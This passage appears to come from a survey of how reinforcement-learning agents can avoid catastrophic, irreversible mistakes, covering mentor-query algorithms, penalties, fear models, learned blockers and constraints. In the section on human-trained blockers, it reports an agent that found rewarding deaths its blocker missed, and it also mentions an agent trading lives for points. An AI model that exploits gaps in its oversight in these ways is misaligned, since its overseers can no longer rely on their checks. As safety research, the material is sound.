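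The proof considers an agent that has tried any given plan, such as crossing a frozen harbour, n times with poor results. The agent can't rule out an environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more crossing brings maximal reward forever. If it stopped after n crossings, it would fall short of the best possible value in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after every further crossing, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop crossing for good. The argument covers every plan a computer could follow, for any number of steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this result the Try Everything lemma.

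If crossing the harbour destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0 each time, the chance of surviving k crossings is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. If the risk per crossing is 1 in 1,000, as on a bad short road, the chance of surviving 10,000 crossings is about 0.005%.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring without loss. But earlier asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer can avoid this result by giving up on optimality, as people do. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never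 tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

An agent that weighs probabilities can reach the same decision. In an example from the paper, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, it expects to lose more than it gains from any further attempt. It then has good reason to stop, even though it may miss the better action forever.

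### The assumptions that remain

Any useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the world or about what is available to the agent. Besides assuming that errors are recoverable, theorists have used three others. The first is that the agent has prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy already known to be safe, which is how some constrained methods guarantee no violations. The second is that it has an action that is always harmless, and the third is that it can ask someone for help.

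Before the flood, the robot had a harmless action, because it could always take the safe road.

### Learning when to abstain

An agent with a harmless option still has to decide when to risk something else. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model this decision over T rounds. In each round, the agent sees a situation x, a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates might be the temperature and the amount of traffic. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned beforehand, which gives a reward of r(x) on average. The reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, because a single action can do enormous harm but rarely enormous good. For the robot, abstaining means taking the safe road, and committing means taking the short one, which saves at most a minute.

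The point x = 0 stands for the conditions in which the agent learned its policy, and committing there pays more than 0. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the average payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The distance ‖x‖ from familiar conditions therefore limits how bad committing can be. With L = 1, committing at distance 10 has an average reward above −10.

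Their first theorem concerns an agent that commits without looking at the situation, as standard bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying every option once. Suppose r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. (The distance might be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so that each possibility adds 1 to the average.) If the agent commits in the first round, its expected regret is at least

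$$\mathbb{E}\big[0 - (1 - L\lVert x_1\rVert)\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 = \infty$$

No later success can make up for that. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing blindly doesn't help, and neither does committing with a small fixed probability.

Caution has limits too. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from familiar conditions, and a coin toss has decided whether committing always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − LT. The agent can't tell which until it commits. Committing even once carries a 50% chance of losing LT − 1 in a single round, while never committing carries a 50% chance of missing a gain of 1 in each of T rounds. Expected regret is proportional to T either way. This is the same problem as Heaven or Hell, except that the agent can also choose to enter neither.

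When some situations are familiar, the agent can learn at a limited price. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around x = 0, called the trusted region, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average payoff μ̂ from committing in each cube. The agent keeps committing in a cube until

$$\hat{\mu} + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

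Here γ(k) is a margin for noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k after k commits, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. Once this generous estimate is negative, the agent abstains in that cube permanently. The agent is thus optimistic inside the ball and pessimistic outside it. Over a million rounds the ball has a radius of 13.8, so with L = 1 the expected loss from a single commit is at most about 14.

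Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus T times the share of situations that fall outside the ball. The second term reflects the reward lost by abstaining where committing might have done better. For any fixed distribution of situations, both terms divided by T approach zero as T grows.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with a single feature, x. In the hardest test, the reward for committing was 1 − |x| and extreme situations were common. Their algorithm learned where to commit, while a standard algorithm for the same kind of problem did very badly. When extreme situations were rare, the standard algorithm did well without any caution.

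The model suits dangers that grow gradually as conditions become stranger, but it is a poor fit for the short road. A crash there is a rare jump from a gain of 1 minute to a loss of 5,000, on a trip that looks like any other. The model treats that jump as noise, and the designer has to give the algorithm a bound on the noise's variance, σ². For crashes of this size, the bound is in the millions, which makes the margin γ(k) very large. A robot planning a million trips would still have a margin of at least 10 minutes at the end of them. A bad short road loses only 4 minutes per trip on average, so the robot would almost certainly never rule it out, and would lose about 4 million minutes.

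Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the algorithm must know L and σ². They also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because a long enough future can make up for any finite loss. The algorithm also needs a harmless way to abstain, which a car in fast traffic does not have.

### Asking a mentor

A person who already knows what to do can supply what the agent can't safely find out. In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues let the agent query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the chance that action yₜ avoids catastrophe in situation xₜ at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's, where π^m(xₜ) is the mentor's action:

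$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The goal is for this total to approach zero as T grows, which is much more demanding than the usual goal for regret per step. An agent that adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to each of a million steps has negligible regret per step but a 63% chance of disaster overall. The total can shrink as T grows because the agent knows T from the start and can be more careful when it has longer to run.

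The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help must also approach zero, or the agent would never become self-sufficient. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues don't let it observe the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

To use an old answer in a new situation, the agent relies on an assumption they call *local generalization*:

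$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in x and doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′. If a doctor has said how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

### Too few questions, near-certain catastrophe

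Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

Their construction places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe is L divided by twice the number of sections. The action that is safe throughout can differ from one section to the next, so an answer in one section does not help in any other.

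Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, with L = 1. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Although that risk is small, there are so many wrong choices that the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

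The proof depends on the mentor's behaviour being arbitrarily complicated, with more independent sections as T grows. Real mentors usually follow some pattern, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the guarantee holds whatever situations the agent meets. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every combination of answers. If only the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee also requires situations to be random enough that an opponent can't choose them exactly. Rules of the form "cross unless the ice is thinner than some limit" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because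 an opponent can keep choosing thicknesses closer and closer to the limit.

Under either condition, both total regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero. The first part of the algorithm, a variant of a standard method called Hedge, gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy differs from the mentor's answers. This limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The second part asks the mentor whenever the mentor has not already answered with the proposed action in a similar situation. This limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. With n features, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

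### From survival to reward

A robot that never leaves the depot is safe but useless. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could stay safe and also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions, and the 2025 paper shows that it can. The 2025 paper measures regret by comparing the mentor's total reward with the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

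The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm and builds on it in three steps, called reductions. This algorithm predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer every time, and there are good bounds on how many mistakes such an algorithm makes.

The first reduction shows the learner only about k answers, at steps chosen at random out of T. The learner updates only on those answers. Its mistakes increase by a factor of T/k because it goes about that many steps between updates.

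The second reduction adds the rule for unfamiliar situations. The agent follows the algorithm's proposed answer if the mentor has given the same answer in a situation within a distance ε of the present one, and otherwise asks. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. For example, suppose there are a million trips, one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, two actions, and every constant in the bounds equals 1. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^(3/4), or about 32,000, and ε to 1/√T, or 0.001. The agent makes at most about 360 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001, so the extra chance of catastrophe is at most 36%. It asks about 34,000 questions, on 3.4% of trips. Over a billion trips, the limit on the extra chance falls to about 9%.

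The third reduction, from reward to survival, does not change the algorithm. The survival guarantee holds for any payoffs that satisfy local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that measure how much the agent's actions change where it is likely to go next. If the agent is unlikely to stray from the kinds of states the mentor would reach, it can't lose much reward by being in the wrong place. Even if it lost all later reward after straying, its expected loss would be at most T times the chance of straying. Regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret in survival. Because survival regret shrinks as T grows, reward regret grows more slowly than T. In the example, the bound allows a loss of up to about 360,000 out of a possible million, so the guarantee is still weak after a million trips.

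Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward, with less and less help, in an unfamiliar world that is never reset and where some mistakes are permanent. High reward here means nearly as much as the mentor earns. The agent in this model never observes its own rewards, so it cannot tell when it could do better.

### Other kinds of help

Kosoy's agent can outperform the advisor it learns from. It occasionally delegates a step to the advisor and observes the advisor's action and its result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it takes a best action with at least some minimum probability. An advisor that picks at random among harmless actions qualifies. Always delegating to such an advisor would give poor results, but Kosoy's agent eventually finds the best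 actions and takes them every time.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, the agent takes the action, which can't be a trap because sane advisors don't enter traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

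Kosoy measures the horizon by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound on regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the bound on the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. Ignoring other factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations. These figures look much better than those of Plaut and colleagues, but Kosoy's bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses and require a finite number of states, whereas a robot on a public road rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

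In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) give the learner a different sort of help. It can specify a policy and ask to see what happens when someone carries it out. In a large class of irreversible environments, regret grows as √T while the number of requested steps grows only as log T. But regret and the number of steps both depend on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that both can be proportional to T in the worst case. Someone also has to be able to test the policy without suffering the consequences, which for the two bridges would require a spare robot or a very good model of the bridges.

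Cohen, Catt and Hutter follow their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which hands over to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of handing over falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The theory guarantees only that Mentee *explores* safely, so it can still enter a trap while doing what it estimates to be best.

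Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address that gap in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a hugely negative reward is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new could gain it little and, as far as it knows, lose it a great deal. When its best plan looks bad enough, it hands control to a mentor. It also does so at random, for long stretches that become less frequent, so that it can learn what the mentor knows. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than T, and that the agent, when acting on its own plan, never brings about a sufficiently simple event that no mentor has brought about before. An event is simple if a short program could recognise it as it happens.

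This mentor needs to know only one safe action in each situation, whereas the human overseers who blocked catastrophic actions in Atari games had to recognise every dangerous one. But the random handovers to the mentor become less frequent only slowly. After a million steps, the agent still has a 1% chance of starting one at each step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 each lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. The agent also relies on an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

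### How well the assumptions hold

All of these results leave part of the problem to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, so their guarantee is useless if the mentor is bad. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

The short road shows how much a mentor has to know. Suppose the mentor knows no more than the robot about whether the road is bad. If the mentor stays on the safe road, the robot learns to do the same and has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition, even if the short road is good and the robot loses a minute on every trip by avoiding it. If the mentor takes the short road and it is bad, the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding a crash over 1,000 trips, and the robot has succeeded if it does about as well. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply in either case, because a mentor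 who avoids a good road never takes the best action and a mentor who uses a bad one is taking a harmful action. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem allows the robot to use the road once a mentor has used it. A mentor can pass on what is already known, but if nobody knows the crash rate, someone still has to find it out.

Local generalization is also a strong assumption. A road at 1 °C and a road at −1 °C are close in temperature, but one is wet and the other may be icy. The assumption can still hold if L is very large, but the limit on the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to L. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would put the two roads far apart. They argue that the agent doesn't need the whole description, only a reliable measure of how far it is from the nearest relevant precedent. But they liken such a measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar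 inputs, which they call a major open problem. If the icy road is wrongly measured as familiar, the agent won't ask for help. Without local generalization, though, no agent can guarantee avoiding catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the situations are random.

The bounds also get much worse as features are added, because the number of answers needed to have a precedent near every situation grows exponentially with the number of features. In the example with a million trips and one feature, the agent asked for help on 3.4% of trips. With ten features and the same constants, it would ask at random on 53% of trips, before counting any questions about unfamiliar situations. The limit on the extra chance of catastrophe would be above 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. A camera image has far more than ten features. An agent would do better if only a few combinations of features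 mattered and it knew which ones, or if it started with a large set of recorded answers, which Plaut and colleagues suggest as future work. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

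## Penalising catastrophic actions and blocking them

The simplest way to teach an agent to avoid a catastrophe is to subtract a large number from its reward each time it causes one. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, as long as someone can recognise a catastrophe after it happens. The delivery robot already learns this way, because each crash counts as a loss of 5,000 minutes. But the penalty has no effect until the agent has caused the harm, and an agent that learns with a neural network may later forget what it learned and cause the harm again.

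### How large a penalty

A penalty that is too small leaves the best policy unchanged. If the short road is bad and the penalty for a crash is only 500 minutes, the average crash loss is half a minute per trip, which is less than the road saves, so the robot does best to keep taking it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show that the penalty r for an accident of probability p must be far larger than 1/p. The variance of the total reward then grows with pr². With a penalty of 5,000 minutes, pr² is 25,000, so the robot's reward from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 158 minutes around an average loss of 4. A larger penalty doesn't make the crash risk easier to learn, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the average crash loss.

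Delay raises the required penalty further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, where it loses C at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then loses C forever. If it acts safely, it earns at least r_min forever. The safe action always has the higher discounted total if

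$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 1.7 if disaster follows within 100 steps, and about 23,000 if it can take up to 1,000.

Large penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) trained agents to cross a grid where lava occasionally covered some tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm, mostly learned not to move. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore estimates, as the agent learns, the smallest penalty at which the best policy also minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) adds a continuous reward, based on a model that interprets images and text, to steer a simulated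 car away from danger before it hits anything. The car learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, provided it earned nothing after a collision.

### Why the lesson fades

An agent in a small world can keep a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. Once it has recorded a crash in one entry, nothing it learns about other actions or states changes that entry. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead estimates the value of all actions with a single neural network, which it keeps adjusting to fit past experience, usually drawn from a replay buffer that stores its most recent steps.

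In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe how an agent that trains on a buffer of past experience can learn to avoid a catastrophe and then forget. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, uneventful steps fill the buffer and push out the old examples of it. Further training then changes the network's estimates for dangerous states, with no data left to correct them, and the agent gradually returns to those states. Even if the buffer keeps everything, catastrophes make up a smaller and smaller share of it. Lipton and colleagues compare the problem to a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to. This is a harmful case of *catastrophic forgetting*, the term for any loss of an old ability while a neural network learns a new one, whether or not the result is harmful.

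They built a very simple game to demonstrate this. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, moves one small step left or right each turn, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes too far right, it falls off. The player only has to turn back before the edge. The DQN quickly learned to do so, but with more training it ended up always moving right. On Cart-Pole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

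### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states that came just before it in a danger buffer, and earlier states in a safe buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that it never has to delete the dangerous ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both buffers, and its output lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action:

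$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here r is the reward for the step, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next state s′, and λ sets the strength of the fear penalty. The agent therefore still gets a warning several steps before a disaster, even long after the original crash has left its replay buffer.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a fear radius of 5 steps sometimes gave warning too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues widened it to 20. In three Atari games, they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three and reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as an ordinary DQN. They suspected that it had found a strategy that traded lives for points. Training an ordinary DQN more often on its stored catastrophes,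 without a fear model, did not help.

The added fear distorts the agent's goal, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, then the agent's average reward per step falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, that is 0.01. The limit is less useful when the agent has to work close to danger to do well. Their example of a robot barber, which earns more for a closer shave, seems to be such a case, since a fear radius wide enough to give warning might also cover the best shave.

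The method also works better for dangers the fear model can learn to recognise, such as ice or a lorry, than for those that give no warning, such as a loose stone. Suppose loose stones cause the crashes, and half the states in the safe buffer also come from the short road. Because the fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both buffers, its best estimate of the risk would be about two-thirds everywhere on that road, although the real risk is 1 in 1,000 per trip.

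Intrinsic fear helps the agent remember catastrophes, but the agent still has to cause the first ones. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that need by showing the agent a few example sequences of images that lead to a fatal state. A memory network lowers the agent's reward when what the agent sees resembles those examples, so the method works only for dangers that someone already knows how to show. The agent learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated pavement-walking task that gives no penalty for dying. When the researchers changed the threshold for the fear response, some agents became so cautious that the researchers compared their behaviour to an anxiety disorder.

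### Blocking the action

A blocker is a person or program that intercepts a dangerous action before it takes effect, so it can prevent even the first catastrophe. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined blocking with a penalty. When the agent tries to step into a lava pit, the blocker leaves it where it is and gives it a reward of −200, so the agent learns that the step is bad without falling in.

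One test of the idea used a simplified version of Pong in which moving the paddle too fast was the catastrophe and a short program was the blocker. After 400,000 actions, an agent that received only the penalty was playing almost as well as the blocked one. But its total reward over training was about five times worse, because it had repeatedly broken the speed limit while learning.

A blocker can limit harm even when its estimates are imperfect. Abel and colleagues show that if its estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth, and it blocks every action rated more than 2β below the highest-rated one, it never blocks the truly best action and never allows one more than 4β worse. Counting one trip at a time, a bad short road is 4 minutes worse than the safe road, so the blocker is certain to block it only if β is below 1 minute. This requires estimating the crash rate to within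 1 in 5,000.

### Four and a half hours of watching

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to block catastrophic actions by watching a person do it. They called the method human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL) and tested it on three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

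For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network on which actions the person had blocked and allowed. The network scores each proposed action, and the researchers set the blocking threshold low to try to catch every catastrophe, accepting some false alarms. The network then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

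The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it, but that is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the best score an agent could achieve, so a catastrophe would always lose an agent more than it could gain. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them altogether.

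To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong under a blocker. They switched off its learning, its random choice of actions, or both, and counted how often it still attempted catastrophic actions.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

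When random choice was removed but learning continued, the attempts rose to about one in every 13 episodes, so random choice was probably not the main cause. They stopped only when learning was switched off as well, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Switching off learning is only a partial remedy, because the agent can then no longer improve and might be frozen at a bad moment. HIRL keeps the blocker on permanently.

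A permanent blocker has to withstand an agent that keeps trying new things. In Road Runner, losing a life in certain ways increases the score. An early version of the blocker kept deaths low for about 16 million frames, but then the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike the examples in the blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. An agent searching for reward will eventually find any mistake by the blocker that leads to more reward, even if it has no intention of deceiving the blocker. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

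### The cost of watching

The human time the scheme needs is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker has to learn from. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure is so low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and its attempts fell to about 1 in 100,000 observations. If the person had started watching then, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break. A safer agent gives its blocker fewer examples to learn from, which makes the blocker harder to train. Faster learning can add to this problem, because the agent stops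 attempting catastrophes sooner. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

Training a blocker for the delivery robot would be harder still. Suppose the robot crashes when it meets both ice and a lorry, and a person can see the crash coming. If this situation arises on 1 trip in 1,000, collecting 120 examples takes about 120,000 trips. At ten minutes per trip, that is 20,000 hours of supervision, or about ten years of full-time work. The examples would also prove little about the blocker's reliability. By the rule of three, even a blocker that caught all of 120 new attempts could still miss up to 2.5% of future ones.

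Saunders and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. This would lower ρ, but it relies on the person's attention. If the person misses one attempt in 100, collecting 120 examples causes about one real catastrophe. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. But the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, which is much the same problem as building a perfect blocker.

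### Remembering danger

The most direct way to keep an agent from forgetting its mistakes is to record every one. In their lava experiment, Shperberg and colleagues stored each catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and blocked the agent from repeating it. The agent with the table learned the best route, while agents trained with the two most cautious comparison methods almost never moved. When ten agents shared one table, they learned about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes in total. A fleet of delivery robots could share records of its crashes in the same way.

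But the table works only if the agent can recognise a state it has seen before, and a robot with a camera almost never can. Someone also has to identify the action that caused the harm. That action may be a turn taken long before the crash, and if the crash happened by chance, there may be no mistake to find.

Agents that rely on neural networks still forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned four parking tasks in turn. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, two of the algorithms quickly became much worse at perpendicular parking. For an agent with a replay buffer of a million entries, the paper suggests the same explanation that Lipton and colleagues gave a decade earlier, that data from the old task gradually disappears. More encouragingly, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that in language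 models and simulated robots, online reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. However, that comparison measured how well models kept their general skills, and a model could keep most of those and still forget a rare danger.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remember how to act safely when their tasks change. A simulated robot arm had to do a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. One method was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected harm at each update. The CPO agent's safety violations jumped when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the agent returned to a task it had already learned. In an earlier study, *On the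 Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), the same group had also found that CPO forgot more than a method designed to preserve old skills.

The group's own method, Safe EWC, subtracts safety violations from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. It avoided the jump and had almost two-thirds fewer total violations than CPO. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so some of its safety probably came from doing less. Replaying old experience might have been another solution, but the computer ran out of memory on this test.

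### Learned blockers since 2017

Recent work on robot arms has made more progress on the shortage of dangerous examples. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) produced them deliberately instead of waiting for an agent to attempt them. A program altered recorded expert movements, for instance by lowering the arm into the table or loosening its grip so that an object slipped. It carried out most of the altered movements in simulators and labelled them by what physically happened. Of 25,434 short stretches of movement, 7,392 were hazardous, or about 1 in 3.4. At that ratio, a person working at the speed of the Pong overseer would need under six minutes to label 120 hazards.

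Their blocker, Safe-Guard, scores the risk of each planned movement using a predicted image of its outcome, and makes the arm retreat if the risk is too high. Scoring takes 32 milliseconds, faster than a person can react. In simulation, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering the success rate. After training on 258 more examples, all checked by a person, it reduced hazards on a real arm from 43 to 6 in 60 staged trials. On a separate set of 300 questions, it assessed 94.2% of movements correctly, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which was trained specifically for the task.

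A hazard rate above one in ten trials is still far too high where a single mistake could kill someone. The test was also easier than Road Runner in one respect, because the arm's policy stayed fixed while Safe-Guard monitored it, so it could not learn rewarding movements that the blocker would miss. Safe-Guard learned about some dangers that no contact sensor would register, such as a knife moving towards a hand, but its builders had to think of those dangers first.

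Other systems reduce the work of the person who supervises a robot arm while it learns. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a program to take over when the arm stops making progress. The share of steps on which a person had to intervene fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But an arm can be making progress and still be about to cause harm, for example if it is finishing its task by sweeping a glass off the table.

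*GAINS* (2026) accounts for people who intervene inconsistently, and reduces unsafe exploration by choosing actions according to their worst likely outcomes. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a fear penalty with an expert who takes over only where the car's decisions are unreliable. This is close to the selective supervision that Saunders and colleagues proposed.

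*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in human effort. Across five tasks, including towel folding and plugging in a USB connector, people intervened on only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under an earlier system that relies on a human operator. Because automatic help can hide how capable the robot arm is, the program regularly lets the arm act without it. This does little harm in a task like towel folding, but in a dangerous task each such test would expose people to an agent without its automatic safeguard. A person must also be present to take over at any time. The 0.77% counts only the steps on which that person acts, so it is not comparable with the 110 days in the Pong calculation, which measure time spent watching.

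## Limiting expected harm with constraints

If the company penalises crashes directly, it has to choose the size of the penalty before training starts. A constraint lets it set a maximum crash rate instead, and the learning algorithm looks for the penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary Markov decision process with a second score, the cost, and a limit d on the cost the agent may expect to incur. If J_r(π) is the total reward expected under a policy π, and J_c(π) is the total expected cost, the agent has to solve

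$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

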